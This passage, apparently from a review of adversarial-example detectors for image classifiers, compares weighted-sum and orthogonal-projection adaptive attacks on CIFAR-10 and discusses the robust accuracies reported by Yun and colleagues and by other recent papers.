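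Yun and colleagues combined the reconstruction error with a test of how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed. They ran an untargeted weighted-sum attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. Robust accuracy, which here counts a rejected attack as a success for the defence, was 23.4% with λ = 0.25, 22.6% with 0.5 and 20.7% with 1, but these differences are within the variation between runs. At looser thresholds, λ = 1 was clearly the strongest. It was also the largest value tried, so a higher one might have worked even better.

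Orthogonal projection did worse than the weighted sum here, leaving a robust accuracy of 33.7%. The projected attack followed an earlier paper's protocol, so other settings may account for part of the gap. Still, the result shows that an evaluation shouldn't rely on projection alone. Yun and colleagues' comparison with older detectors illustrates the same problem. They list DLA's robust accuracy as 62.6% at a budget of 0.01, which matches the 37.4% success rate of Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal attack. Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack succeeded 83% of the time, which would leave a robust accuracy of only 17%.

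With an adversarially trained classifier, the reported robust accuracy rose to between 93.3% and 93.6%. This is the best recent result for a detector, but Yun and colleagues were testing their own detector and used the same three values of λ. They say that stronger optimisation and restarts still need testing. They also ran a gradient-free attack, which left robust accuracy at 97.6%, but it used only the classifier's output and did not try to evade the detector.

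Other recent evaluations still use a weighted sum without tuning the weight. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for groups of images, subtracts its detection statistic from the classification loss with a fixed weight of 1. If the two terms have very different scales, the detector term may have little effect on the attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the record of broken defences and names only two kinds, neither of them detectors, that have withstood adaptive attacks. These are adversarial training and defences with a mathematical guarantee, known as certified defences.
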